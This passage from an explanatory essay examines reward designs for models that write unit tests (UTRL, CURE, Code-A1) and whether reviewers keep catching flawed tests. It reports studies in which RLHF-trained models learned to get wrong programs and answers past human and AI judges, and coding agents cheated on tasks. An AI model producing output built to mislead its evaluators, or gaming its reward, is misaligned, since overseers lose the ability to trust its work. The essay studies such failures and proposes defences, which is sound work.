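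However, UTRL can reward over-strict tests. The reward counts every program that fails a valid test, including a correct program that differs from the reference solution. For example, the test-writing model would earn credit if `assert ratio(1, 3) == 0.3333333333333333` failed a correct program that rounds its answers. CURE would penalise the same test if that program were among the correct solutions. Lee and colleagues don't report how often their tests reject correct programs.

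UTRL's developers measured test quality by using the tests to choose among 32 programs that Qwen3-8B wrote for each contest problem. With tests from Qwen3-4B before training, 9.8% of the chosen programs were correct. This rose to 14.9% after UTRL training, compared with 13.3% for GPT-4.1's tests and 20.3% for the benchmark's own tests. The developers also used UTRL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same number of tasks as a CURE model built from the same base model. With UTRL's tests, 14.1% of the chosen programs were correct, compared with 9.7% for CURE's. These models are now old, and the comparison comes from UTRL's own developers.

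*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate models, but lets the test-writing model read the solver's program before writing five tests for it. Half the test-writing model's reward depends on the tests being valid, and half on the program failing them. After the first round, the half based on failures depends instead on whether the new tests are harder than those that earlier programs failed.

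| Design | Highest possible reward | Reward if every program passes |
|---|---|---|
| RLSQM with two properties | 2 | 2 |
| Simple reward tested against CURE | 1 | 1 |
| CURE with ten wrong solutions | 10 | 0 |
| UTRL | 1 | 0.15 |
| Code-A1, first round | 1 | 0.5 |

### Whether people notice

No study seems to have followed people reviewing tests while the model that writes them is being trained. The closest evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which concerns programs and answers to questions rather than tests. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's approval or an automatic substitute for it.

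The researchers had too few human judgements for the programming experiment, so they needed a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded Deepseek-Coder-7B whenever its program passed the two easiest of a problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

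Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students' approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes after training, but the statistical evidence is weak with so few people (*p* = 0.049).

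Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, which the model had never seen. Programs written after training also had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so students relied more on running tests. One program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

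The experiment is as much about low-coverage tests as about persuasion. The training reward and the students' tests mostly used simple inputs, so a program could satisfy both and still fail on harder inputs. When the researchers used all the official tests as the reward, more programs were correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

### Objections to the experiment

Wen and colleagues also trained a model to answer questions about long stories. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward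 model was never given the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the automatic part of the experiment for one of the two rewards. With the full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy was barely better than chance, though the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The original result was therefore fragile, and the missing text wasn't its only cause. Wen and colleagues replied that limiting the information was realistic, since people often can't check a long source.

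The objection weakens the programming result less. In that experiment, about a third of the task descriptions were cut short, and programs had a strict length limit. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit encouraged dense code that people found harder to read. This may have exaggerated the effect, but they didn't rerun the programming experiment or the human evaluations, and nobody else seems to have repeated the human evaluations. These evaluations are therefore only suggestive evidence that people can become less reliable evaluators as a model trains, and the size of the change may not apply elsewhere.

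### Why an early detection rate may not last

Training a model to write tests can change its mix of flaws, and therefore the share that reviewers catch. Suppose the model writes 200 flawed tests, and reviewers catch 82% of the 100 easy-to-spot flaws and 16% of the 100 hard ones, or 49% overall. If the lab rewards tests that reviewers approve, training might eliminate 90 of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones. Reviewers would then catch about 24 of the remaining 110, or 22%, even though they are as skilled as before.

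If the lab still assumed a detection rate of 49%, it would estimate from 24 justified objections that there were about 49 flawed tests, less than half the true number. Training has still improved the tests in this example, because reviewers miss 86 flaws instead of 102. But training could also make hard flaws more common, because reviewers approve most tests that have them.

An experiment with AI judges shows that wrong answers can become harder to recognise without becoming rarer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using each model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. An untrained copy of the judge assessed answers from before and after one round of training. The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the share of them that the copy accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from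 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Using other judges helped only a little. A Llama judge not used in training accepted 48% of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers before training and 57% after. A Gemma judge's acceptance rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even when a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to approve an answer, the rate rose from 44% to 55%.

Zhou kept the models' accuracy low, at about 20%, by having them answer without showing their reasoning. The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so it can overstate a weak model's accuracy by more. When the models could reason step by step, the judge overstated their accuracy by only about 9 to 13 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. People may also respond differently from AI judges.

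A change in the solver can also lower the test-writing model's detection rate. After Lee and colleagues updated the solver in UTRL, the share of its programs that the model's tests caught fell from 62.6% to 37.5%. Some of the drop must reflect programs that were now correct rather than a loss of detection. Further training of the test-writing model raised the share to 44.7%, but a third round brought no clear improvement.

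### Reviewing tests from an author in training

A lab should therefore measure its reviewers' performance again whenever it substantially retrains the model that writes the tests. If it uses planted flaws, it should base some of them on mistakes that the latest version makes, since reviewers might catch older mistakes at the same rate as before. Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements of two versions of a model, and Zhou tracked an AI judge over five rounds, but nobody seems to have tried measuring reviewers of tests repeatedly.

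Keeping the author and solver separate removes a model's direct incentive to write easy tests for its own solutions. Code-A1 produced better solvers than a single model that wrote both. But the single model couldn't read the programs it was testing, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separation. The author and solver also started as copies of the same model in both Code-A1 and UTRL, so they may misread a task in the same way. A lab could start them from different models, which neither study tried.

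The lab can also hold back tests that neither model sees and that play no part in the reward. Such checks worked well for measuring overall progress. Wen and colleagues learned from the full set of official tests that their programs hadn't improved, and Zhou learned the same from a hidden answer key. Held-back tests may add less when the aim is to identify individual cheats. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat and found that held-back tests improved detection only minimally, while an AI judge was highly effective in clear cases. The equivalent check on a model that writes tests would be to run each new test on a hidden set of right and wrong programs. CURE couldn't use its own trusted tests for this, because they already help to determine the reward.

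The most effective change in Zhou's experiment was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, which reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. When the same procedure supplied the training reward, acceptance stayed at zero. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. A human reviewer could likewise work out `ratio(7, 2)` before seeing the value in the assertion. Reviewers would still make some mistakes, as TiCoder's users did, but those mistakes wouldn't depend on how convincing the author's test had become.
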